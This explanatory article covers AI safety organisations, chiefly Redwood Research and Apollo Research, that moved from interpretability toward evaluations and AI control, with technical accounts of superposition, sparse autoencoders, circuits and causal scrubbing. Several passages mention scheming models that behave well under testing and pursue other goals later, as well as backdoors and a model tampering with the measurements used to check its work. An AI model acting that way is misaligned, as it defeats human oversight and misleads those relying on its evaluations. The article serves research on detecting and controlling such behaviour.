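# AI safety nonprofits that moved away from interpretability research

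## Interpretability, its funders and what counts as changing course

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, are not written by hand. A training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and engineers cannot say why the resulting system works. Between 2021 and 2023, several new organisations in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, made interpretability a main part of their work. Most of them later gave it less weight or dropped it, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California; Conjecture, an investor-backed company in London; and Apollo Research, a London group that at first operated under a charity's legal status.

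These organisations may have moved away from interpretability because they judged it unpromising. Research groups also change course when money runs short, when a better project comes along or when they cannot get access to the models they would need to study, and these reasons look much alike from outside. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the research and of the grantmaker that paid for much of it. People also mean several things when they say an organisation "left" interpretability, so it helps to specify which.

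### Neurons, superposition and the tools for untangling it

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before, multiplies each by a learned number (a weight), adds up the results and passes the sum on if it is positive. People can sometimes tell what a neuron does directly from its weights. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article on the image-recognition network InceptionV1, describes a neuron that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. This work is an example of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts whose function people can understand.

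Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers checked whether the three shared some subtle feature and concluded that they did not. Neurons with several unrelated triggers make the weights much harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

The car detector gave a clue to why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in one pure car neuron. The researchers called this superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons.

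A simplified example with two neurons that can take negative values shows why superposition can work. Their joint activity is a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. Two concepts fit without interference, one along each axis. Three also fit, more or less, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present alone at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the reading along each of the others is cos 120° = −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two concepts are present together, each reads ½ instead of 1, and the scheme begins to fail. Superposition is therefore useful when concepts rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. With thousands of neurons, the number of nearly perpendicular directions becomes enormous.

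Superposition seriously complicates auditing a model. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work, gave an example in a brief that Bergal and Beckstead published as *Interpretability* (2021). An auditor who sees a "female" neuron excite a "nurse" neuron and inhibit a "doctor" neuron has found bias, but it is hard to say what the auditor has found if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

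Sparse autoencoders became the most popular remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Write x for the list of neuron outputs at one layer. The autoencoder computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Df. Training minimises

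‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f).

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second rewards leaving most of f at zero, and λ sets their relative weight. Each column of D is a direction in the network's activity. Its length is fixed so that shrinking f and stretching D gains nothing. Researchers hope that each direction matches one concept. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reports more than 30 million such features in one mid-sized commercial model and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

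Dictionaries of features do not copy a model's activity very well, though. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the model's activity at one point with a version rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues also object that the method describes a network's activity but leaves out the machinery that produces it. That objection motivates parameter decomposition, which splits the network's weights instead of its activity into simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

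A probe is a simple classifier that learns from a model's internal activity to detect one property, such as deception. Researchers collect cases where the property is present and cases where it is absent, record the activity x in each, and fit a weighted sum w·x + b that separates the two groups. This takes little compute and requires no theory of how the model works. But researchers must know in advance what to look for and have trustworthy examples of it, and a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy asked for studies of how useful probes are for monitoring language models, so the question was still open then.

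All these tools contrast with behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by what it says and does, without looking inside.

### Why deception made people want to look inside

Behavioural tests are enough to find most faults in a product. In his brief, Olah distinguishes problems that developers can anticipate, which testing will catch, from problems nobody thought to test for. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a model works out that it is in training, behaves well until training ends, and then pursues other goals. Safety researchers now mostly use the term "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers or users did not intend. More testing may not help against a competent schemer, because it would behave well during the tests. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

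In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Apollo's founders (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) argued that auditors would eventually need some access to a model's internals, because they expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural evaluation. Apollo made a milder claim in a later job notice, *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, which said that examining internals and behaviour together gives stronger assurance than examining behaviour alone.

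The argument that behavioural tests could fail against a capable enough model does not show that interpretability will be ready by the time such a model exists. Advocates of interpretability knew how far off that was. Olah wrote in 2021 that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. InceptionV1 came closest, with about 30 per cent of its neurons understood. The largest circuit (a group of linked neurons and weights) that anyone had reverse-engineered had some 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model. Hobbhahn and colleagues conceded at launch that interpretability could not yet be used effectively on state-of-the-art models.

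### Why it looked like work for a small organisation

In 2021, a new group with a dozen staff could not train a frontier model, but it could study the internals of a small one. Olah recommended studying individual features and circuits as a low-risk starter project because people who looked for new ones reliably found them. In 2025, Amodei still thought the field was well suited to academics and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and much of it does not need huge computing resources.

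Funding was also available. Olah's brief was part of a 2021 call in which Beckstead and Bergal, then at Open Philanthropy, offered up to $1 million over two years for alignment projects, with interpretability as one of four directions. They listed free language models, such as GPT-2, for applicants who needed one. Interpretability also had goodwill among specialists. On Apollo's public funding page on Manifund, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that an ideal agenda for a new organisation would look much like Apollo's mix of deception evaluations and interpretability.

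Still, the funder behind the 2021 call was particularly interested in scaling interpretability to larger models. Small models made the field easy to enter, but interpretability would have to work on large ones to be useful for safety.

### Open Philanthropy and its two kinds of grant

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, supported both Redwood and Apollo. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, having by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The old name still applies to grants made before the change. The organization chooses causes that are important, neglected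 and tractable, meaning that additional work or money is expected to produce progress.

An organisation may spend a general support grant on any of its work. A project grant pays for one stated piece of work, and the Center for Effective Philanthropy notes that such grants often leave out overheads. The 2021 call offered project grants, which required a progress report every six months and could not be renewed, though grantees who did outstanding work might be invited to apply for more funding.

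A group on a project grant has to go back to its funder if it abandons the project, but a group on general support can drop a whole research programme without breaking the grant's terms. The funder's opinion of the change may not become visible until renewal. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave grantees this freedom. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *Projects, People and Processes* that it preferred to bet on people and, once their plans looked sensible, tended to give money "with no strings attached, in case plans change".

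Coefficient Giving's later written guidance is more cautious. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which closed in January 2026, set a higher bar for general support than for project grants. The funder expected an organisation's plans to align closely with that organisation's past successes, and it advised those whose plans diverged significantly to apply for a project grant instead. These rules applied to governance applicants, so they suggest how the funder thinks but were not the terms on which Redwood or Apollo received money.

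Start-up grants fall between the two types because they fund a whole organisation based on a plan. In its public entry for a June 2023 grant, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, Open Philanthropy described a new organisation that would study how to tell whether AI models are safe, "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive".

### Three legal forms

Apollo began as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity. A fiscal sponsor acts as a new group's legal home, receives grants on its behalf and shares its tax status with it. Apollo had 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities, through Rethink Priorities (Apollo Research, 2023). Redwood is an independent nonprofit with its own board and no owners.

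A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* (The Fletcher School) describes it as a business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares. Apollo Research became a PBC in January 2026, citing growing demand for its work and the need for scale. It raised money from investors and reserved a board seat for an independent director with a mandate to put the mission first (Apollo Research, 2026).

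An organisation's legal form determines which funding it can get. In footnotes to an earlier version of its governance call, *Request for proposals*, Open Philanthropy restricted general support to charities, their foreign equivalents and 501(c)(4) social welfare organisations. It counted sponsored projects as organisations for this purpose. For-profit companies could receive only restricted grants, which Open Philanthropy expected to be rare.

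### Four kinds of change

People use "moved away from interpretability" for changes that have little in common as evidence.

- A new method within interpretability. A team that stops reading single neurons and trains sparse autoencoders, or drops autoencoders for parameter decomposition, has given up on a tool. It evidently still thinks the job can be done.
- A shift of weight between teams. The interpretability group carries on, but new hires and management attention go elsewhere. This is a comparative judgement, and the other work may simply have become more attractive.
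- Full departure. The organisation ends the work. Of the four this tells most against interpretability, but the cause may still be a shortage of money, or researchers leaving for an employer with better access to models.
- A change of legal form. Becoming a company reveals something about funding and ambition. On its own it is no evidence about any line of research, though customers and investors may well influence what comes next.

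Redwood's first big project was adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it on them. The aim was a text-writing model that would never describe someone getting hurt. Redwood took up interpretability afterwards, so its later move to AI control (safety measures designed to work even if the model itself cannot be trusted) was the second change to its main programme.

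Evaluations were part of Apollo's plan from the start. Hobbhahn and colleagues announced an interpretability arm and a behavioural arm on the same day, and said they would "fail fast" on their interpretability bets so that they could expand or abandon them. They also named a PBC as a possible future form, depending on whether philanthropic money was available and whether they could find a product that both sold and improved safety. The 2026 conversion was therefore an option in the founding plan. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation was hiring for a team that monitors AI agents and had a governance team working on loss of control.

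| Year | Redwood Research | Conjecture | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Starts as a nonprofit; works on adversarial training | | |
| 2022 | Makes interpretability its main research focus | Starts as a company, with interpretability among its first projects | |
| 2023 | Moves away from interpretability and takes up AI control | Turns to "cognitive emulation", a plan for AI that reasons in ways people can follow | Launches in May with an interpretability arm and a behavioural evaluations arm |
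| 2025 | | | Interpretability gives way to evaluations for scheming |
| 2026 | | | Becomes a PBC in January; builds monitoring products alongside its evaluations |

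## Redwood Research's interpretability work and its test for explanations

In 2022 Redwood's researchers tried to explain how a real language model does a simple task, and they devised a test called causal scrubbing to check whether such explanations are right. Some explanations that had looked convincing, including some of Redwood's own, got low scores. Redwood gave up interpretability in 2023, partly because of those scores.

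### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the team named the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

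GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each word in the text and updates these lists over 12 layers. Each layer contains neurons and 12 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. The team studied only the attention heads.

A model can solve the task in three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues matched each step to a group of attention heads.

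- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They register that the name has occurred before and pass on where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group of heads away from both Johns.
- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent along one route with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" then fell sharply, that route mattered. The team identified three name mover heads this way. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it drew only on a single name. That name was among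 the top five predicted words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and some were unexpected. Two heads reliably make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. Others copy the name only when researchers disable the regular name movers. These backup heads complicate the approach, because removing a part to see what it does can change what the other parts do.

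Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. The circuit should do the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include every part that the model uses for the task (completeness) and include nothing else (minimality). It did much better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest tests. The role of the neurons was another gap in the explanation. GPT-2 small still did the task when the researchers disabled the neurons in any one layer after the first, but not when they disabled the neurons in all of those layers at once.

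The task became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because so much earlier work exists for comparison. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 outlines the circuit fairly well when asked, but credits the discovery to Anthropic. Later checks suggest that such circuits are only approximate. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports statistical tests on several published circuits. In two of them, researchers could remove 20 per cent of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

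### When concepts share neurons

Redwood also worked on the theory of superposition. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked when training will give a concept a dimension of its own and when it will make concepts share. Write W_i for the direction that represents concept i. The capacity of that concept is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

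where the sum runs over all concepts, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the concept has to itself. It equals 1 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls as they overlap. Three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, overlap with one another by −½, so each concept has capacity 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Together the three use up exactly the two dimensions available. Total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions, so training has to ration it.

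Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best allocation for a small network that learns a weighted sum of squared inputs. Each input i has an importance v_i. The inputs also have a kurtosis k, which is high when an input is usually near zero and occasionally large, as happens with rare concepts. For k above 3 the result depends on a cut-off λ, which is higher when there are fewer dimensions to go round:

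- if v_i is above λ, the concept gets a full dimension;
- if v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1), the network ignores it;
- in between, the concept shares.

No concepts share space when k is 3 or below, but when k is 11, for example, concepts share space if their importance lies between a fifth of λ and λ. In this model, superposition is the best use of limited space when concepts are rare and moderately important, so better training would not remove it. The algebra assumes independent inputs and an unusual activation function, although experiments with other functions gave a similar pattern. The paper offered no way to recover the concepts inside a real model. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders for this.

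### How causal scrubbing works

Interpretability researchers had mostly checked their explanations with whatever experiment suited the case. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general test. If a network works as a researcher claims, many changes to its internal activity should not affect how well it performs. Causal scrubbing makes all of those changes at once and measures the performance again.

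1. The researcher draws the network as a graph of components, and draws a second, simpler graph of what the network supposedly computes. Each node of the simpler graph corresponds to a component of the network. Any component without a counterpart is irrelevant according to the hypothesis.
2. The researcher picks a reference input and notes the correct answer to it.
3. Working back from the output, the researcher replaces the activity of each relevant component with its activity on another input, drawn at random from those that the hypothesis treats alike at that point. If a component supposedly checks whether a number is greater than 3, an input with an 8 can stand in for one with a 5.
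4. Irrelevant components get their activity from an input drawn at random from the whole dataset.
5. The swaps continue back to the start of the network, so one output may combine activity from dozens of inputs.
6. The researcher compares this output with the correct answer for the reference input, which gives a loss (a measure of error), and averages the loss over many reference inputs.

The score is the share of performance recovered:

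share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss when the answers are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means the swaps did not raise the loss on average, and 0 means the network did no better than with shuffled answers. Scores below 0 and above 100 per cent are possible.

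The numbers in this example are invented. A small network labels very short film reviews as positive or negative. Half the reviews contain "good" and half contain "bad", and one in ten of each kind has "not" in front. One component detects "good" or "bad", another detects "not", and the network labels every review correctly. If the loss is the share of wrong labels, L_model is 0 and L_random is 0.5.

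Suppose a researcher claims that only the good/bad component matters. For the review "not good", that component may take its activity from any review containing "good", while the other component takes its activity from a random review. Nine times out of ten, the random review has no "not", and the network wrongly outputs "positive". The network also misclassifies a review without "not" one time in ten, when the random review contains "not". The scrubbed loss is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the share recovered is (0.5 − 0.18) / 0.5 = 64 per cent. Adding the "not" component to the hypothesis raises this to 100 per cent.

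If only one review in a hundred contained "not", the incomplete hypothesis would recover 96 per cent, even though the scrubbed network would mislabel 99 per cent of the reviews with "not". A high average can therefore hide near-total failure on rare inputs, which seriously limits the test's use for finding models that misbehave only occasionally.

Wang and colleagues had disabled attention heads by replacing their activity with an average. Redwood Research preferred to swap in activity from another input, because the network may never produce the average in normal use and because averaging removes variation that other parts of the network may depend on.

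### Results on two small models

Redwood first applied the test to a small transformer it had trained to decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The model was almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003. Redwood had already worked out an explanation by other means, in which two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains as many opening as closing ones, and a third checks the nesting depth at every position to make sure no parenthesis lacks a partner.

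| Hypothesis about the parenthesis checker | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts; a third checks nesting depth | 88% |
| The two counting heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 93% |
| Adds how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| Adds how the depth-checking head gets its information, but not the counting heads | 84% |
| Adds both | 72% |

More detailed claims scored lower because they permit more swaps and have more chances to be wrong. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly incorrect in several ways.

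The figure of 72 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The loss was 4.30 with shuffled answers and 1.22 under the fullest hypothesis, but a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent, about the share of strings that were balanced, would have a loss of 0.57. Redwood's researchers pointed this out and said they should have included the comparison. They still considered the result meaningful, because the scrubbed network gives very confident answers and each wrong one adds a lot to its loss.

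The second subject was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no neurons. Redwood used it to study induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. If "Dursley" appears early in a text and the text later reaches "Durs", an induction head raises the probability of "ley". In the usual account, a head in the first layer marks each piece of text with the piece before it. The induction head, in the second layer, finds the place where the preceding piece matches the current one and copies the piece at that place.

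In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's team tested this account on text where induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the team replaced the induction heads' activity with activity from unrelated text. The percentages here are shares of that 0.053 gap, so they are not comparable with the parenthesis scores, which use shuffled answers as the baseline.

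| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous pieces | 62% |
| Matching uses the last three pieces of text | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads keep their normal activity, with no swaps | 91% |
| Matching uses three pieces, and three first-layer heads act as if they used only the current piece | 86% |
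| Adds a rule for when the previous-piece head skips a piece, as it does at some quotation marks | 89% |

The usual account of induction heads includes separate claims about what a head looks for, what it matches against and what it copies. These claims recovered 51, 79 and 90 per cent when tested separately, but 35 per cent when tested together, which is close to the product of the three. Moderate errors in each part of an explanation can make the whole explanation poor.

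The team reached 91 per cent by claiming less, exempting four attention heads from the swaps. This did not satisfy them, so they went on to the more specific versions in the last two rows.

### What the scores mean

A low score shows that the hypothesis as stated is wrong or incomplete, because something it treats as irrelevant affects performance, but a good explanation may still exist. Revising the induction hypothesis a few times raised its score from 35 to 89 per cent, although the final version is much messier than the textbook account. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers who had published the original work on induction heads, they guessed the initial score roughly correctly.

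Some months after causal scrubbing was published, one of the researchers behind it wrote that their biggest regret was having thought its scores were easy to interpret: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 per cent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. A lower score could mean either that the explanation was mostly right with minor gaps or that it was too incomplete to be of any use for safety. The researcher proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, for example whether they help to construct inputs that make the model fail.

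Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who worked on both papers and on causal scrubbing, wrote more bluntly in a later review that the method's main contribution was negative results, including mediocre ones for the indirect object circuit. Shlegeris argued that explanations score badly because they really are unimpressive. An early commenter had worried that the test was too strict a standard for calling something a circuit. Shlegeris had little sympathy for this concern, because a true hypothesis should survive the swaps it implies are harmless.

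*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that causal scrubbing gave some false hypotheses perfect scores. The researchers tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew, using software and computing power from Redwood. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, giving lower scores to hypotheses that got more of the order wrong.

In one case the program adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2, so its average error is 2. The last number in the list is always +1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that this number is irrelevant, +1 and −1 can be swapped. A quarter of the time the swap cancels the program's mistake and the error is 0, a quarter of the time it makes the mistake worse and the error is 4, and otherwise the error stays at 2. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent. Such cancellation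 is more likely when the model does its task badly, because the model then has more room to improve on some inputs, which can offset harm on others.

Shlegeris replied that causal scrubbing is best seen as working out one strong prediction of a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can make true predictions. Shlegeris also suggested letting an adversary choose the set of permitted swaps that makes a hypothesis look worst. Redwood had meanwhile begun to look at the loss on individual inputs, where cancellation is visible.

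Another critic in the same discussion wanted to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's, without using the correct answers. The reply was that Redwood wanted to explain average performance, and a direct comparison would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise. The critic answered that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs might be decisive on another. That objection seems right for safety work, where the concern is that a model will behave differently when its circumstances change.

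Redwood Research had listed other limits from the start. The test cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. An explanation can also score too highly if it omits parts of the model that push against the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that do this. The test can also be slow, because in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

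Some readers thought causal scrubbing was too close to causal abstraction, a framework from researchers at Stanford that also tests a simple causal model of a network by swapping activity. Redwood's researchers replied that they knew that work and had forgotten to cite it, but considered their algorithm importantly different. Researchers have since developed causal abstraction further, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability. Fewer researchers took up causal scrubbing, which Shlegeris blamed on the effort of implementing it and the lack of any reward for making one's own explanations look bad. Other researchers did use it on toy models, and one found that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up quite well.

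### REMIX

In October 2022, before any of this criticism appeared, Redwood Research invited applications for REMIX, a paid research programme built around the method and planned for that winter in Berkeley. It expected to accept 30 to 50 people, most of them for December or January and each for at least a month. Applicants needed some programming and linear algebra but no background in interpretability. After a week of training, they would split into small groups and explain more behaviours of language models, mainly GPT-2 small.

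Redwood wanted many more examples like the indirect object circuit, partly to learn whether different models do the same thing in the same way. It also hoped to find people to hire and to practise running a large joint project, in case AI safety later needed one. Redwood had expected work by dozens of newcomers to be unreliable without an agreed standard of evidence. Causal scrubbing made the plan look feasible by providing that standard, and Redwood planned to require the test for all serious results.

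The announcement called mechanistic interpretability "one of the most promising research directions" for preventing an AI takeover, but it also included Shlegeris's doubts. Redwood had picked behaviours such as indirect object identification because they looked easy to explain, which Shlegeris called "streetlight interpretability". He suspected that such simple algorithms are the exception, and that models mostly rely on huge numbers of correlations and rules of thumb. When Redwood first tried to find out how a model chooses between "is" and "was", the choice seemed to depend on a very large number of small effects.

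## Why Redwood Research left interpretability

Redwood lost confidence in interpretability in the winter of 2022–23, while REMIX was still running. The fullest account of this and its other changes of programme is *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around mid-2025 by Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined Redwood at the end of 2021. They are frank about their mistakes, but they were recalling events from two to four years earlier, and they are the researchers who stayed after the others left. Colleagues who left because they still believed in interpretability might explain the change differently.

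### From adversarial training to interpretability

Redwood began its research in mid-2021 with about six people and a project to make a language model write stories in which nobody gets hurt. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) justified adversarial training by pointing to high-stakes settings, where a single failure could be catastrophic and worst-case performance matters most. They trained a classifier to filter the model's story continuations and gave human testers software to help them find injuries the classifier missed. An early progress post, *Redwood Research's current project*, defended the project as reasonable applied work on alignment, though the team was still unsure about many parts of it.

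In late 2021 Redwood's leaders thought the project had gone well, so their first change to the programme was to expand it, dividing the organisation between adversarial training and interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks they judged the project a success too early. In September 2022 Redwood staff admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short, with failures even in random samples.

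Redwood had also presented the results too favourably at first, and it apologised. Shlegeris attributes the overstatement to pressure to look strong while Redwood was competing for recruits with the recently founded Anthropic. He thinks a team new to this kind of research should have begun with a one-month project, so that failure would have wasted little time.

Redwood had several reasons for taking up interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic had shared unpublished work on how language models compute. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Redwood often consulted, thought the plan was reasonable and suggested some directions. Shlegeris also believed the work suited him, because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts.

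Shlegeris now regrets that last reason most. He thinks the field needed people to run many quick, simple experiments and report what they saw, as biologists might have done with the first microscope, while Redwood was looking for one general method. He also thinks the ambition of interpretability suited Redwood badly. Researchers who understood models completely could check whether a model was plotting against them, so people who aim for that understanding have little use for a plan that works with limited time and resources. Shlegeris considers such planning Redwood's real strength. Greenblatt puts more of the blame on inexperience, such as not knowing when to give up on an approach.

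### How Redwood lost confidence

Shlegeris and Greenblatt trace their pessimism about interpretability to two bodies of work from 2022. One was causal scrubbing, which shook them by giving low scores to explanations they had believed in. The other was Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was", most of which Redwood never published.

Greenblatt worked mainly with models of two to four layers. The choice between the two words accounts for a fairly large part of these models' loss. He rewrote the model's calculation as a sum of first-order terms, which capture how individual words affect the prediction, and higher-order terms, which capture more complicated interactions. He then read large amounts of web text to see what the terms did. He found many small effects, including a rule that gave a word more weight if it had a capital letter and another rule that partly cancelled the first. He saw no way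 to reproduce the model's behaviour except by training another model.

The work is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it. Greenblatt says that the higher-order terms took a great deal of compute, and he suspects that his way of splitting up the model did not match how models work. He also says the results may not fully carry over to large models, though he thinks those are mostly no easier to explain.

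Shlegeris also doubts that neural networks contain units comparable to proteins above the level of the mathematical operations themselves. Proteins are a useful unit in biology because a protein's parts are attached to one another and interact far more with each other than with anything else in the cell. If networks have no such units, any simpler description of a network will leave out a lot. This is a conjecture about networks in general, and it goes far beyond what Redwood's experiments tested.

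During REMIX's week-long holiday break in December 2022, Shlegeris spent time alone in the classroom considering whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and grew steadily more sceptical. Greenblatt recalls that they were already pessimistic before the programme began, partly because published papers had led them to expect a deeper understanding than anyone had. They went through the safety problems that might require looking inside a model and found that, for many of them, the best first project did not involve explanations people could understand.

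*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a broad attack on the field, gives the best-known outside explanation. It suggests that Redwood may have stopped because simpler methods usually worked. The podcast partly supports this, but simpler methods were only one consideration, alongside the poor scores, the complexity behind "is" and "was", and the mismatch with Redwood's strengths.

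Redwood was still working on model internals in the first half of 2023, when it looked for problems where methods that use a model's internals should beat methods that use only its behaviour. One project tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, while the model was running. The team began with elaborate methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and found that simple ones did better. Simple methods also did best on a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which a model interferes with the measurements people use to check its work. Greenblatt says the second project was harder because the models the team had then were weak, so timing probably contributed to the disappointing results.

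Shlegeris and Greenblatt now say that Redwood should not have done interpretability. Shlegeris would rather have used the time to work out what a realistic safety plan required. In a January 2024 review, he wrote that he was glad causal scrubbing had at least helped persuade them to stop. He still thinks interpretability may be worth doing for reasons other than those that first attracted him, so his regret is largely about how Redwood used its time. Neither he nor Greenblatt blames a shortage of money.

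### Criticism of Redwood's staffing and changes of agenda

In spring 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement from which Redwood recruited most of its staff. They counted around ten layoffs and resignations, and at least two disruptive changes of agenda that each led to several people losing their jobs. The critics partly blamed a lack of senior researchers. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to the experience of a new PhD graduate.

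Critics thought that better-informed leaders would have expected the first project to fail, because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial inputs. They also objected that REMIX had brought in so many junior people, often with too little supervision, for work that Redwood intended to drop within six months. But they credited Redwood for being willing to abandon an agenda that was not working.

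Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project that fails can be made to look foolish in hindsight. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but was slow to notice that its methods were not working. He added that it might have moved to interpretability faster if it had noticed sooner. Steinhardt rated Shlegeris above most people with a doctorate in machine learning, though weaker at experiments. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dismissed many PhD requirements as gatekeeping. He argued that standard machine learning experience does not help much in interpretability and can teach bad research taste, although he too wanted Redwood to hire more experienced people. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that its output was too low and blamed this largely on its structure and management.

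Shlegeris and Greenblatt have since conceded much of the criticism. Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months, which Shlegeris now calls foolish. He also regrets that Redwood failed to recruit Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind, because either could have made a larger staff work much better. The figures below are mostly the two men's recollections, but the spring 2023 figure is the critics' count.

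| When | Size | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 staff | Adversarial training |
| January 2022 | About twice as many | Adversarial training and interpretability |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, many of them interns | Adversarial training and interpretability |
| Spring 2023 | 10 researchers | Methods that use model internals |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time staff | AI control |
| Mid-2025 | 12 full-time staff | AI control and related work |

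Redwood shrank partly because it changed its agenda. Some people left because they were excited about interpretability, and others left partly because Shlegeris wanted them to go. The adversarial training team left as its project faltered. At its smallest, Redwood had only two researchers, Shlegeris and Greenblatt.

### The move to AI control

Redwood's work on AI control, which assumes that the model may be untrustworthy, grew out of a 2023 conversation with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She asked what they would do if they had to align powerful AI immediately. Greenblatt spent two weeks on the question, and then months. Shlegeris and Greenblatt noticed that almost every promising measure they could describe clearly would stop an AI from doing something, detect when it did, or set up checks and balances. They also liked that researchers could test such measures and improve them incrementally,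 which they had struggled to do with explanations of networks.

Two or three people finished the first control paper in about four months. Redwood's leaders then seriously considered dissolving the organisation and joining AI companies to put the ideas into practice. Staff who asked about job security learned that they had none, which made hiring harder. Redwood eventually decided to continue.

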